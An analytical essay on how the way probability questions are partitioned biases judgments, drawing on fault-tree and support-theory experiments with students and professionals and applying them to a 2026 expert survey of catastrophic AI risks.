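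Past accidents show that experts leave things out of analyses of new technology. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five of its emergency cooling systems. The systems were supposed to be independent, but their electrical cables weren't far enough apart. A fault tree could have had a branch for every cooling system and still missed that one fire could disable them all. Similarly, the designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

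If a technology has a long enough record, engineers can use its overall failure rate to check whether a fault tree is missing branches. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, and that figure includes failures from causes no engineer had listed. If a fault tree for a typical new dam gave a total failure probability of one in 10,000, engineers would have good reason to look for missing branches.

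The physicist John Holdren, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, made a related argument about nuclear power in 1976. He thought a safety analysis of such a complex system was so likely to contain serious errors that the tiny accident probability it produced was meaningless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analysis of an AI system puts the chance of a catastrophe from all listed causes at one in 10,000, and that there is a 5% chance it has missed a route to catastrophe that carries a 1% risk. The possible omission adds one in 2,000, five times the total for the listed causes.

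## Experiments in which more detail raised or lowered a judgment

In the car experiments, dividing a branch changed people's answers more than adding detail within it. In experiments on other subjects, whether more detail raised or lowered people's judgments depended mainly on which examples the researchers named and on whether people judged them together or one at a time.

### Causes of death and trial verdicts

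The best-known unpacking experiment behind *Support Theory* is about causes of death in the United States. One group of participants put the probability of death from a natural cause at 58%. A second group judged three causes that together cover the same deaths, and gave 22% to heart attacks, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, 15 percentage points more than the first group's estimate. About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the second group's total was more accurate.

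People might have taken the researchers' choice of causes as a hint that those causes were common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit was unrelated to family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies than when they judged probabilities. Asking how many of 100 AI companies will have a serious incident might therefore produce less subadditive answers than asking for the probability that one particular company will.

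The effect is less reliable when the whole list appears in a single question. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) described a criminal trial and asked one group how probable it was that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" and gave a higher median answer, perhaps because the first group hadn't thought of a hung jury. People also gave death from homicide a higher probability when the question mentioned killings by acquaintances and by strangers. But Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted such a rise three times and observed it only twice.

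Listing examples of a harm can also make it seem worse. Van Boven and Epley (2003) asked people how severely to punish an oil refinery whose pollution had increased respiratory disease. People wanted a harsher punishment when the description named asthma and two cancers as examples. If AI experts react similarly, examples in a risk's definition could raise their ratings of its severity as well as its likelihood.

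### The hottest day of the week

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) worded a question about next week's weather in two ways. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day suggests two outcomes, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven.

The 94 participants also answered similar questions about a lacrosse title and a share price. When the wording suggested many outcomes, 49% of answers equalled one divided by that number of outcomes, compared with 19% when it suggested two. Answers of one half made up 19% of responses to the two-outcome wording and 8% of responses to the many-outcome wording.

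To test whether the seven-way wording simply makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked another 42 people whether the hottest day would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so giving each day an equal share yields 71%, above one half. This time the seven-way wording raised the average answer, from 61% to 72%.

Wording still affected judgments when people had some relevant information. After participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, their median estimate of her chance of getting an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the other wording. In a final study, 23% of participants chose a risky bet on a share price over a sure payment when the wording suggested two outcomes, compared with 11% when it suggested 30.

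Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies and published their plan before collecting the data. The table compares their effect sizes with the originals. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers, or, for the bet, a similar measure for percentages. The 2003 paper didn't report results for the first three questions separately, so Ding and Feldman estimated one original effect for all three.

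| Question | Equal shares, two-way and many-way wording | Median answers in the replication | Original effect | Replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 24% and 15% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% and 14% | 20% and 15% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM's shares rise most of 30 | 50% and 3% | 10% and 5% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 60% and 71% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
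| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 70% and 50% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Choosing the bet on IBM | 50% and 3% | 21% and 24% chose it | 0.32 | 0.08, in the opposite direction |

The share-price question and the bet showed no reliable effect, and the lacrosse result was statistically significant on only one of the two main tests. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, calls the outcome "mixed".

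The replication also gives rough values for w, the strength of the pull towards equal shares. In the weighted-average formula, the gap between the two groups' mean answers equals w times the gap between their equal shares. For the Sunday question, the means were 31.9% and 26.7%, and the equal shares differ by 35.7 percentage points, so w is about 0.15. No single value would work for every question, because the same calculation gives 0.47 for the weekday question, 0.31 for the job offer, 0.08 for lacrosse and 0.04 for IBM.

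These figures may also understate the pull, because many people ignored the wording. Of those asked the two-way Sunday question, only 19% answered within five points of one half, while 34% answered within five points of 1/7, probably because they thought of seven days anyway. For the IBM question, about 41% of both groups answered 8% or less, close to the equal share for 30 companies. AI experts may likewise compare a risk with all the others they know about, even if a survey mentions only one.

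The failure to replicate the bet result is weak evidence that wording doesn't affect decisions. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose most, so the bet had the higher average payoff only if IBM's chance was above 20%. The median estimates of that chance were 10% and 5%, so most people had reason to refuse the bet with either wording. The replication also paid everyone the same amount whatever they chose, while in 2003 some participants received what they had chosen.

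*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports that when people gave a range instead of a single number, their lower and upper estimates still depended on the suggested number of outcomes. When the suggestion conflicted with the correct division, though, some people widened their ranges to cover both.

### Opposite events that add up to too little

In both support theory and the equal-shares formula, the judged probabilities of two opposite events add up to 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, asked some people how probable it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how probable it was that gasoline freezes at the lower temperature. The two average answers added up to less than 100%, which neither formula allows.

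One possible reason is that people who know little about either liquid find little evidence for the claim in front of them and don't consider that there is just as little for the opposite claim. If the two claims had equal support but people gave the opposite claim 1.5 times its proper weight, they would judge each claim 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, probable, for a total of 80%.

Later experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, produced totals both above and below 100%. Ding and Feldman's data also include a small example of a total below 100%. People who got the 30-way wording gave an average of 18.0% to IBM's shares rising most and 75.5% to the opposite, a total of 93.5%, even though they answered one question right after the other.

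AI experts could make the same mistake about obscure risks. One group might estimate the probability that interacting AI systems are more likely to cause a market crash by colluding than by copying one another's errors, while another group estimates the probability of the reverse. If both groups answered 40%, each would seem to doubt the cause it was asked about, even though both know little about either cause.

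### Untypical examples

Listing examples of an event can make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had seen this in earlier work, in which students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less probable than death from a natural cause. To find out why, they gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions of people and events. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

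The average judged probability across seven such descriptions was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an atypical one such as horses. The drop to 45% was statistically significant across both students and descriptions, although seven is a small sample of possible topics.

Two more groups memorised words that included the typical or untypical examples, then judged the description with no example, and both averaged 55%. Thinking about horses beforehand therefore didn't lower the judgment, but seeing them in the question did. This suggests that an obscure route to an AI catastrophe would have little effect on experts' estimates if they read about it in a survey's introduction, but could lower those estimates if it appeared in the question itself.

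Students may have thought the question about horses was about a narrower group of pets. Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", in every version. They instead explain the result by proposing that people normally judge a category by its typical members, but also consider an untypical one when it is named.

In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues also found that naming typical examples of a category had no effect on its judged probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less probable than death from "a disease". As Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Sloman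 and colleagues proposed that the named examples can replace the ones people would otherwise have thought of. An atypical example should then lower the judgment if there is less evidence for it than for the example it replaces, and raise it if there is more. Sloman and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

The results could also mean that people sometimes average the evidence for the examples rather than add it. In a 1999 experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, people read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. They thought she was more likely to be a journalist than "a journalist or a realtor", even though the second option includes the first. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add when they think about frequencies or reasons, and average when they judge how well something fits a description. An expert who counts past AI incidents might therefore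 add, while one who asks whether a scenario looks like a typical AI catastrophe might average.

In the four experiments on diversity, with 1,115 participants, people judged descriptions with varied examples more probable overall than descriptions with similar ones. One question was whether an Italian businessman would visit a European city in the next month. The cities named in "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" are more spread out than those in "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", so they may remind people of more places he could go. The researchers had matched the examples for how typical they were and how much evidence there was for them, so neither should explain the difference.

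### Details people already know

In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that a more detailed description often made an event seem less likely, especially when people would easily have thought of the details anyway. They think the added detail takes effort to read and makes the event seem less simple, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Details can also raise a judgment by bringing up possibilities people would have overlooked, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

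In *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012), consumers who imagined reasons for a product to fail judged failure more probable than those who imagined none. But as they imagined more reasons, their estimates stopped rising and then fell. If experts react the same way, asking each of them for 20 routes to an AI catastrophe could produce lower estimates than asking for a few.

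People can also lower their estimate of an overall risk after learning the probabilities of its parts. UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* describes more than a dozen experiments by Uma Karmarkar and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants. In one of its examples, 27% of people carry a gene that could lead to Alzheimer's disease. People who also learn the probability for each gene think the overall risk is lower, although the 27% hasn't changed. An AI risk report that gives an overall probability and then a small one for each route to harm could have the same effect.

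### A hospital cyberattack described in two ways

If named examples can replace the ones people already have in mind, the change in an event's support is

change = support added by the named examples − support lost from the examples they replace.

The judged probability rises if this is positive and falls if it is negative, apart from any effect of longer descriptions being harder to read.

Suppose an expert answering a survey estimates the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will close a large hospital next year. The numbers in this example are invented, except for one value of w. The expert thinks of ransomware, stolen passwords and unpatched software, which have supports of 5, 4 and 3. If the support for no such closure is 28, the expert's estimate is 12/(12 + 28), or 30%.

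The survey's designer could name those same three routes in the question. This would neither add nor replace any routes, so the answer would stay at 30%, or fall slightly if the longer question is harder to read.

The designer could instead name tampering with infusion pumps, false readings in the cooling system and corrupted clock signals, each with a support of 1. If the expert thinks of these instead of stolen passwords and unpatched software, the total support falls from 12 to 8 and the answer falls to 8/36, or 22%. If they replace nothing, the total rises to 15 and the answer rises to 35%.

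A strong route that the expert had overlooked would have a different effect. For example, an attack on a company that stores records for many hospitals might have a support of 6. If it replaced only unpatched software, the total would be 15 and the answer would again be 35%.

The obscure routes would have the opposite effect if the designer gave each its own row. Suppose the expert believes that each of three routes has a 1% chance and that no two can happen together. With w at 0.15, as in the Sunday question, and two possible outcomes per row, the expert would report about 8% for each route, or 25% for the three together. The expert would report about 10% for a single row covering all three. A designer who moves obscure routes from a risk's definition into their own rows could turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

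## Experiments with professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public. Ding and Feldman's large replication used an online panel. Professionals' beliefs might be too firm for a form's layout to affect them. Researchers have tested this with decision analysts, doctors, managers and traders. Knowing more about the subject weakened the effects in several studies, but every group still showed them in some form.

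### Decision analysts and business students

Decision analysts help organisations choose under uncertainty, partly by eliciting probabilities. Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports five studies. Studies 1 and 2 covered separate events and continuous quantities, Studies 3 and 4 tested the effect of knowledge, and Study 5 tested top decision analysts. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe several of the experiments in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005).

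The most expert participants were members of the Decision Analysis Society, a group of academics and practitioners. They estimated how many members the society would have in five years by giving a probability to each of five ranges. Half of them saw a single range for more than 1,000 members and four ranges below it. The other half saw a single range for 1,000 or less and four ranges above it. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

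Members probably had some idea of the society's size, but few are likely to have practiced forecasting it and checking the result. Decision analysts also work on many subjects, so they may get little feedback on any one of them, even over a career of eliciting probabilities.

To see whether knowledge of the subject helps, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students where two stock indices would stand at the end of the year. The students were taking a course on decision models and had already studied probability theory. Their median rating of their own knowledge was 7 out of 10 for the NASDAQ index and 0 for the Jakarta index. One form of the question had three ranges up to 4,000 and one above it, while the other had one range up to 4,000 and three above.

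For Jakarta, the students' median probability for "4,000 or below" was 25% when it was one range and 75% when it was split into three, which are exactly the equal shares. For NASDAQ, the figures were 25% and 50%. The table gives estimates of w, the strength of the pull towards equal shares, calculated as for the Sunday question. These estimates are rough because they rely on medians.

| Group and question | Equal shares in the two versions | Median answers | Implied w |
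|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts, size of their society | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |
| MBA students, NASDAQ | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.5 |
| MBA students, Jakarta index | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1 |

The comparison between the two indices is more informative because the same students judged both. The decision analysts answered a different question, so their lower value could come from their training, their knowledge of the society or the question itself.

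### Why forgetting, ambiguity and hints aren't enough

Splitting a category into separate branches can raise its total judged probability even when the split doesn't remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. Fox and Clemen asked which business school would next top *Business Week*'s ranking. Replacing "a school other than Wharton" with "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" did not raise its judged probability. The total was significantly higher when each of those schools had its own branch, even though both versions named the same schools.

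Forgetting is an even less likely explanation for the numerical ranges, since people don't need to remember anything to see that 1,300 is more than 1,000. This doesn't contradict *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, where Russo and Kolzow traced the neglect of missing branches mainly to forgetting. People may neglect a missing branch because they don't think of it, and still assign too much probability to a familiar branch when it is split into parts.

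The numerical ranges also leave little room for ambiguity, because a society with 1,300 members has more than 1,000 members on any form.

The possibility that participants took hints from the researchers is harder to rule out. The decision analysts could have read ranges up to 1,600 as a sign that their society would grow. In the stock-index study, however, the last digit of each student's phone number determined which index went with which form. The students filled in the assignment themselves, so they could see that it was arbitrary.

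Fox, Bardolet and Lieb also note that hints don't readily explain why so many people gave exactly equal shares. In another experiment they describe, people divided financial aid among students from six income groups, after reading that the groups were arbitrary and that they could give any group 0%. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when they were split into five of the six groups, and 48% when they were combined into one. The warning didn't stop people from spreading the money across the groups.

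### Doctors

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 house officers (doctors still in hospital training) at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told both groups that the woman had only one condition and that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

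Doctors given the short list assigned "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those given the long list assigned the same possibilities a total of 69%, and they put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% on the short list. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the longer list either reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or made diseases they had already considered more prominent. Pain in that location is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so few of the doctors can have needed reminding of it. If doctors had divided probability equally among the listed options, these possibilities would have received 33% on the short list and 67% on the long list, so a tendency towards equal shares could also explain part of the change.

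House officers often learn the right diagnosis within days, after tests or surgery, but they may hear nothing more about a patient they send home. If they never hear that sending a patient home was a mistake, they can't learn from it. *Problems for clinical judgement* (Redelmeier, Ferris and colleagues, 2001) reports that about one in 20 people who come to an emergency department with a heart attack are mistakenly sent home.

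In another experiment, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each judged the likelihood of only one of four outcomes, and knew that colleagues were judging the others.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
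| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

These outcomes divide up a length of time, so forgetting can't explain the excess either. A pull towards one half probably can't explain all of it. In the weighted-average formula with two outcomes per question, no answer can be below w/2, so an average answer of 14% means that w is at most 0.28. Four answers would then total at most 128%, but the 95% confidence interval for the physicians' total is 134% to 194%. Support theory fits better because it allows for people discounting outcomes that the question doesn't mention. However, the individual averages are imprecise, because only about 13 physicians judged each outcome.

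Redelmeier and colleagues also checked whether people overestimate whatever a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 final-year medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. The excess over 100% appeared only when a question left several outcomes unmentioned.

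Hospital doctors see who survives a stay, but they may not find out who is alive ten years later. The physicians therefore probably based their judgments about long-term survival more on published studies than on their own patients. The experiment can't show whether feedback mattered, because the total combines all four outcomes.

Longer lists can also change decisions. Another 148 students in Toronto read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had lupus and took steroids. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of students when the description named sinusitis as one possible diagnosis, and by 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. Some students may have learned something useful from the longer list, so the extra scans weren't necessarily a mistake.

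### Managers and traders

In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo extended the fault-tree research to managers in the hospitality industry. Like the car mechanics, the managers assigned too little probability to "all other problems" when the researchers removed branches from the tree. Managers regularly see their revenue and costs, but this is weak feedback on why businesses fail, because a restaurant closes only once and its owner, staff and bank may blame different things.

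How managers divide a budget may also depend on the categories they are given. In an experiment by Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, described in the chapter in Zwick and Rapoport, executive MBA students allocated a fictional company's capital. The company had three divisions with six regional units in total, and the health care division had only one unit, in America. Students who divided the money among the three divisions gave health care a median of 33%. Those who divided it among the six units gave the same health care unit 20%. Real managers don't see how a unit would have performed with a different budget.

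Scharfstein's study of 165 large conglomerates found a similar pattern in real budgets, with too much investment in weak divisions and too little in strong ones. This could reflect a pull towards equal allocation, but office politics could explain it just as well. The tendency was weaker in companies whose managers owned more of the stock, so having more at stake may reduce it.

Options traders get the quickest feedback of these professionals, because prices move throughout the day and mistakes cost money. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked professional traders to price two kinds of bet. When the traders knew the probabilities, their prices matched the bets' average payoffs. When the payoffs depended on future share prices, the traders had to judge the probabilities themselves, and their prices departed from the standard theory.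 An event affected the price more when it made a payoff possible or certain than when it only made a possible payoff more likely.

In an invented example, a bet pays $100 if a share's price ends the month within a given range, and ten equally likely ranges cover every possible price. A trader might pay $15 for a bet on one range, but only $8 more to add another range to a bet that already covers four. Someone who bought the ten bets separately at $15 each would pay $150 for a guaranteed $100. The traders showed this pattern despite their skill with known odds, and Fox and colleagues attribute it to subadditive judgments of probability.

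Traders may learn little about probabilities even from fast feedback. A trader who gives an event a 15% chance finds out whether it happened, but needs many similar cases to learn whether 10% would have been more accurate.

### Knowledge and practice

Ofir's experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* suggest that knowledge changes how people judge a catch-all category. Among people who knew little about the subject, those who had to think of more reasons for a fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who had to think of fewer, seemingly because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that other problems were rare. People who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. If AI specialists resemble this second group, asking them to think of unlisted risks should be less likely to lower their estimates of those risks. Ofir compared people by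 knowledge, not profession, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from feedback at work.

In 2004, See, Fox and Rottenstreich varied experience directly. They flashed objects on a screen, each in one of four shapes and one of two colours, and then asked people how common each kind had been. Estimates leaned towards one quarter for shapes and one half for colours. This tendency was significantly weaker when people saw more repetitions at a slower pace, but it didn't disappear. The experiment is better evidence for the value of experience than comparisons between professions, which differ in many other ways, but it concerns only frequencies that people could observe.

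### What this implies for AI risk specialists

Experts get much more feedback on some categories of AI risk than on others. A bank's fraud team sees new cases all the time and often learns which suspicious payments were fraudulent. Privacy specialists can follow reports of data breaches. No global AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check forecasts of one against past cases.

Partition dependence should therefore be strongest for the categories with the least evidence. This is an inference from experiments on other topics, none of which tested AI specialists. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* supports it in theory, because in its model people's estimates are closer to equal shares when they know less.

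In an invented example, an expert believes that AI-assisted fraud and loss of control each have a 10% chance of causing the next major AI emergency. The pull w toward equal shares for each row is 0.15 for fraud and 0.6 for loss of control. On a form with five categories, the expert reports 11.5% for fraud and 16% for loss of control. If the designer splits fraud into five, making nine rows, the total for fraud rises to about 17%. If the designer splits loss of control instead, the total for loss of control rises to about 37%. The split raises the estimate for loss of control, the category with less evidence, by about four times as much as it raises the estimate for fraud.

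The amount of feedback can also vary within a category. Security specialists see many cyberattacks, but none that has killed millions of people. Their experience may help them judge whether attacks will become more common but be of little help in judging the worst possible attack. The prediction therefore depends on the severity of the event as well as its category.

The prediction could fail for experts with firm opinions. An expert who has argued for years that loss of control is likely, or that it is nearly impossible, may give the same answer on every form. That would reduce partition dependence without making the answer more accurate.

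Researchers could test the prediction by randomly assigning experts to three groups. One group would see fraud split into subcategories, another would see loss of control split, and the third would see neither split. The subcategories should add no new information. Researchers should require each group's answers to sum to 100%, because people sometimes give an obscure claim too little probability when they judge it by itself. If splitting changed the total probability for fraud as much as the total for loss of control, that would be evidence against the prediction.

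## The 2026 survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues asked AI specialists how likely each of the 24 risks in the Domain Taxonomy was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The average answer was at least 10% for 18 of them. Every expert used the same form, so the study can't show how much the form affected the answers. But the published scale, the averages and the experts' comments give some idea of how much the categories could have mattered.

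### How the survey worked

The team found experts through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public sign-up form and professional networks. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025.

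Experts chose the risks they knew about and judged the severity of only those. As a result, 163 experts rated lack of transparency, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

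The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, discrimination and loss of privacy. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
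| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study. So a risk counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one of the ten columns.

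In the last two rounds, the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but may have made it easier to keep a first guess.

### What the experts answered

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
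| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The intervals show how much the averages might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the averages might be from the truth.

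MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the severity score is the average of the level numbers, weighted by the points each level received. This average can hide large differences in the chance of catastrophe. In an invented example, an expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 and one who puts 50 each on levels 1 and 5 both produce a score of 3, but the first gives catastrophe a 0% chance and the second gives it 50%. A ranking by probability of catastrophe would therefore differ from one by severity score. AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm each got about a 17% probability of catastrophe, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Both are higher than the 12.8% for false information, which made the top five on severity.

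Mitigations lowered the experts' average likelihood estimate for every risk, but all 24 averages stayed above 5%. With mitigations, the average was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralization. The average for competitive dynamics fell further, from 16.6% to 7%.

Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, however, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require mitigation. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument and cite American guidelines for dam safety, although estimates for dams can be checked against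 a long record of failures.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The survey didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe, and the averages leave room for very different answers. If every other catastrophe happened only when dangerous capabilities also caused one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the highest single figure. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, it would be

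1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

If the five risks in the table were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 63%. With mitigations, the chance of at least one risk occurring could be as low as 12%, or about 71% if all 24 risks were independent and had a 5% chance each.

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring from the 18 risks that experts expect at least one catastrophe, because nobody assessed the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The averages also come from different groups of experts, so perhaps no single expert holds all 24 beliefs. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* was less careful and combined the separate ratings into a single "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years.

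The true figure depends partly on how often experts counted the same event under several risks. The team designed the taxonomy to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, according to the paper's supplement, but acknowledges in a footnote to the main text that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap. Other definitions also overlap. For example, deception, manipulation, situational awareness and self-proliferation appear in the definitions of both "dangerous capabilities" and "AI pursuing its own goals".

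Some risks matter mainly because they lead to others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The experts' comments show that they treated such risks differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, and mentioned autonomous weapons, which the taxonomy lists separately. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because its consequences belonged under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but combining the two answers would mix the probability of a cause with the probability of a harm.

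### The effect of a five-level scale

For each risk, experts divided a separate 100 points among five levels of harm, so their answers for one risk did not limit their answers for another. The ignorance prior for each level was 20%.

Suppose an expert believes that a risk has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the pull towards equal shares, w, is 0.3. The weighted-average formula predicts an answer of

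0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

On a scale with ten levels, only one of them catastrophic, an expert with the same belief would answer 3.7%. The power formula, with λ at 0.7 and the rest of the expert's belief spread evenly, predicts a much smaller effect, with answers of 2.6% and 2.0%. Nobody has measured w or λ for AI experts on this scale, so these numbers illustrate a possible effect and don't estimate its size.

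This explanation may apply most to the finding that the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks, even with mitigations. With w at 0.3, the pull towards equal shares would lead an expert who thought a catastrophe was impossible to give it 6%. The most telling case is AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be sentient. The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and several experts commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. One expert gave a chance of more than 99.999% that this risk amounts to nothing, yet the average for catastrophe was at least 5%. That average could come from a pull towards equal shares or from a few very high answers among the 48 experts who covered the topic.

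The pull toward equal shares explains the highest averages less well. In this formula, it can't raise an answer above 20%, so some experts must have believed that dangerous capabilities had a more than 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Equal shares for all five levels would also give an average severity of 3, well below the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities.

This changes if experts saw fewer than five realistic levels. A risk counts as minor or negligible only if it causes no deaths and less than $1 million in losses in five years, which is hard to imagine for a technology used worldwide. Several experts gave these levels few or no points. If they spread their points over the top three levels, the equal share is 33%, and a 1% belief with w at 0.3 becomes 10.7%. A pull towards equal shares could then raise the estimate for a very unlikely catastrophe above the 10% line.

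At least one expert's answers fit neither version. That expert gave unfair discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, which left 0% for catastrophe. With w at 0.3, the formula gives catastrophe a probability above zero, even for an expert who considers only the top three levels. Some experts may feel no pull, and the average would then depend on how many do.

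Comparisons within the survey are more reliable than the percentages themselves. If w is the same for two risks, the equal-share part of the answer is also the same, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. The fall of about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities with mitigations therefore reflects a real difference in belief, which would be about 14 points if w were 0.3. But experiments on other subjects suggest that w is larger where people know less, so comparing a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one is less reliable than comparing two scenarios for the same risk.

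### Other reasons for high answers

Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough for the top level, although the loss is small by comparison. Over five years, it is only $20 billion a year, and some experts thought AI had already passed that mark. One wrote that the cyberattacks that already involve AI cost far more than that, and another wrote the same about AI-assisted financial scams. A third calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers on $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A reader of the headline probably imagines a disaster rather than the ordinary losses these experts were adding up.

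The team had already raised the threshold from $10 billion after six experts tried out the survey. That left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one expert asked where to put them. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds may not match in severity, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Having ten kinds of harm makes the threshold even easier to reach. If a risk had a hypothetical 2% chance of reaching the top level for each kind of harm, and these chances were independent, it would have an 18% chance of reaching that level for at least one. The long list of harms may also have reminded experts of ways a risk could become catastrophic, as support theory predicts.

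A low threshold can't be the whole explanation. If experts had mainly added up existing losses, fraud should have ranked near the top, but it isn't among the five most severe risks. Experts gave AI pursuing its own goals about 17%, although its known losses are much smaller than fraud's.

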